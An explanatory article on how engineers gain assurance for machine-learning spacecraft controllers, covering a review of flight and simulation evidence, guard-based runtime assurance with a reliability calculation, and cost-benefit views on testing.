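In their review, Lu and colleagues show that little flight evidence is available for a safety case about a learned controller. They searched Google Scholar, several publishers and conference proceedings. They included papers in which learned software directly affected a control action or mission decision, and papers on how to run such software on a spacecraft. They counted different versions of the same study as one.

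They then assigned each paper to one category, using the highest row in this table that applied:

| Main form of validation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control in orbit | 3 | 1.5% |
| Physical testbed | 4 | 2.0% |
| Closed-loop test with some real hardware | 5 | 2.5% |
| Flight processor or flight software test | 2 | 1.0% |
| Many randomised simulations, or tests outside the training conditions | 52 | 25.6% |
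| Highly detailed simulation | 6 | 3.0% |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 | 64.5% |

The last three rows make up 93 per cent of the papers. The counting rule makes detailed simulation look rarer than it is, because a paper that ran many randomised tests in a detailed simulator counts only under randomised tests. Flights are not undercounted, because a paper that reports one counts under flights whatever other tests it ran.

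A paper that reports a hardware experiment may not have tested the learned component on that hardware. In one study, eight small vehicles floated on air and followed paths that the researchers had calculated beforehand. This tested how well the vehicles could follow a path, but the learned policy did not choose their movements during the experiment. Another experiment used real camera images but simulated the spacecraft's motion.

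Two of the three papers in the top row cover the same Astrobee flight, and the third covers the InnoCube demonstration. Neither demonstration included enough manoeuvres to establish a low failure rate.

A test on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite, came close to being another demonstration, but the runs in orbit did not include the AI algorithm. Lu and colleagues explain that the researchers ran supporting software in orbit, checked its timing and sent speed commands to the reaction wheels. These commands were open-loop, meaning the software did not use measurements of the satellite's response to choose the next command.

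The OPS-SAT test was still useful preparation, because a learned controller needs working connections to the sensors and wheels.

Lu and colleagues also found no flight test of a system that combined learned perception, navigation, control, fault management and planning. The existing flights are evidence about particular control tasks, while people and conventional software handled much of the rest.

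### How much assurance is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers must understand critical components almost completely. They consider this infeasible for AI, so they rely on simpler guards. A guard may itself use some machine learning if a simpler guard protects against its errors, but the innermost layer should be conventional software. They contrast this approach with the trustworthiness perspective, which relies on evidence about the AI itself.

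They also explain why understanding a system's design is valuable. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running for another n hours without failing. If the design makes engineers 95 per cent confident that the system has no dangerous faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

A simple calculation shows where this confidence comes from. Let c be the engineers' initial confidence that there are no faults, and x the chance that a faulty system would survive the first n hours. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, then:

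chance of surviving 10n more hours = (c + (1 − c)x¹¹) ÷ (c + (1 − c)x)

The result is at least 96 per cent for any x when c is 95 per cent, but it can be as low as about 60 per cent when c is 50 per cent. The test adds only a little to strong initial confidence. The builders of a neural network usually cannot justify such confidence because they do not know why the network works.

Most real designs lie between the two perspectives. Suppose a mission can accept a one-in-10,000 chance of collision. If engineers assume that the network will order a dangerous manoeuvre on every flight, they have to show that the guard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, which takes about 30,000 clean tests. If they can show that the network orders one on at most one flight in 100, the guard only needs a failure rate of one in 100, and about 300 clean tests each of the network and the guard may be enough.

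This saving depends on the network and the guard failing independently, so engineers need good reason to believe the guard will still work when the network fails.

AIAA is more worried about the effort that assurance takes. Its task force argues that standard verification requirements can take a lot of work without showing that a complex autonomous system is safe. It wants extra rigour only where safety improves to match, and criticises certification that tries to prove safety instead of managing risk. Long government programmes with fixed requirements also struggle to keep up with technology that changes as quickly as AI.

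The cost of extra testing is harder to justify for spacecraft that are inexpensive or fly only once. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost over a fleet, but many exploration missions are one-offs. If losing a spacecraft would cost $1 billion, $5 million of extra testing pays for itself by reducing the chance of loss by half a percentage point. For a $20 million satellite, the same testing would have to reduce the chance by 25 percentage points.

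This calculation includes only the owner's loss. A company may reasonably take a large risk with its own cheap satellite, but it should not take the same risk near a crewed station or someone else's spacecraft. AIAA also supports architectural safeguards such as runtime assurance, so its position is compatible with much of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A sensible project would spend most of its assurance budget on the guard and its sensors, and drop checks on the network that do not help predict its behaviour.

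Practitioners are still looking for a better approach. The main goal of a symposium held alongside KISS's October 2026 short course was to begin work on "a new assurance paradigm". The programme included a talk by Eric Wolff of the carmaker GM. Its outline describes using foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, to help self-driving cars perform reliably in varied conditions. That approach is closer to the trustworthiness perspective, and it is easier to support with evidence from a fleet of cars than from a spacecraft visiting a world for the first time.

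The programme's last talk, by James Keane of JPL, covered possible missions over the next 20 to 30 years, including long drives across the Moon and groups of robots working together. Its outline ends with the question "Is autonomy essential?" It may not be for a mission that can wait for instructions from Earth, and the mission's engineers could then avoid having to assure a learned controller by not flying one.
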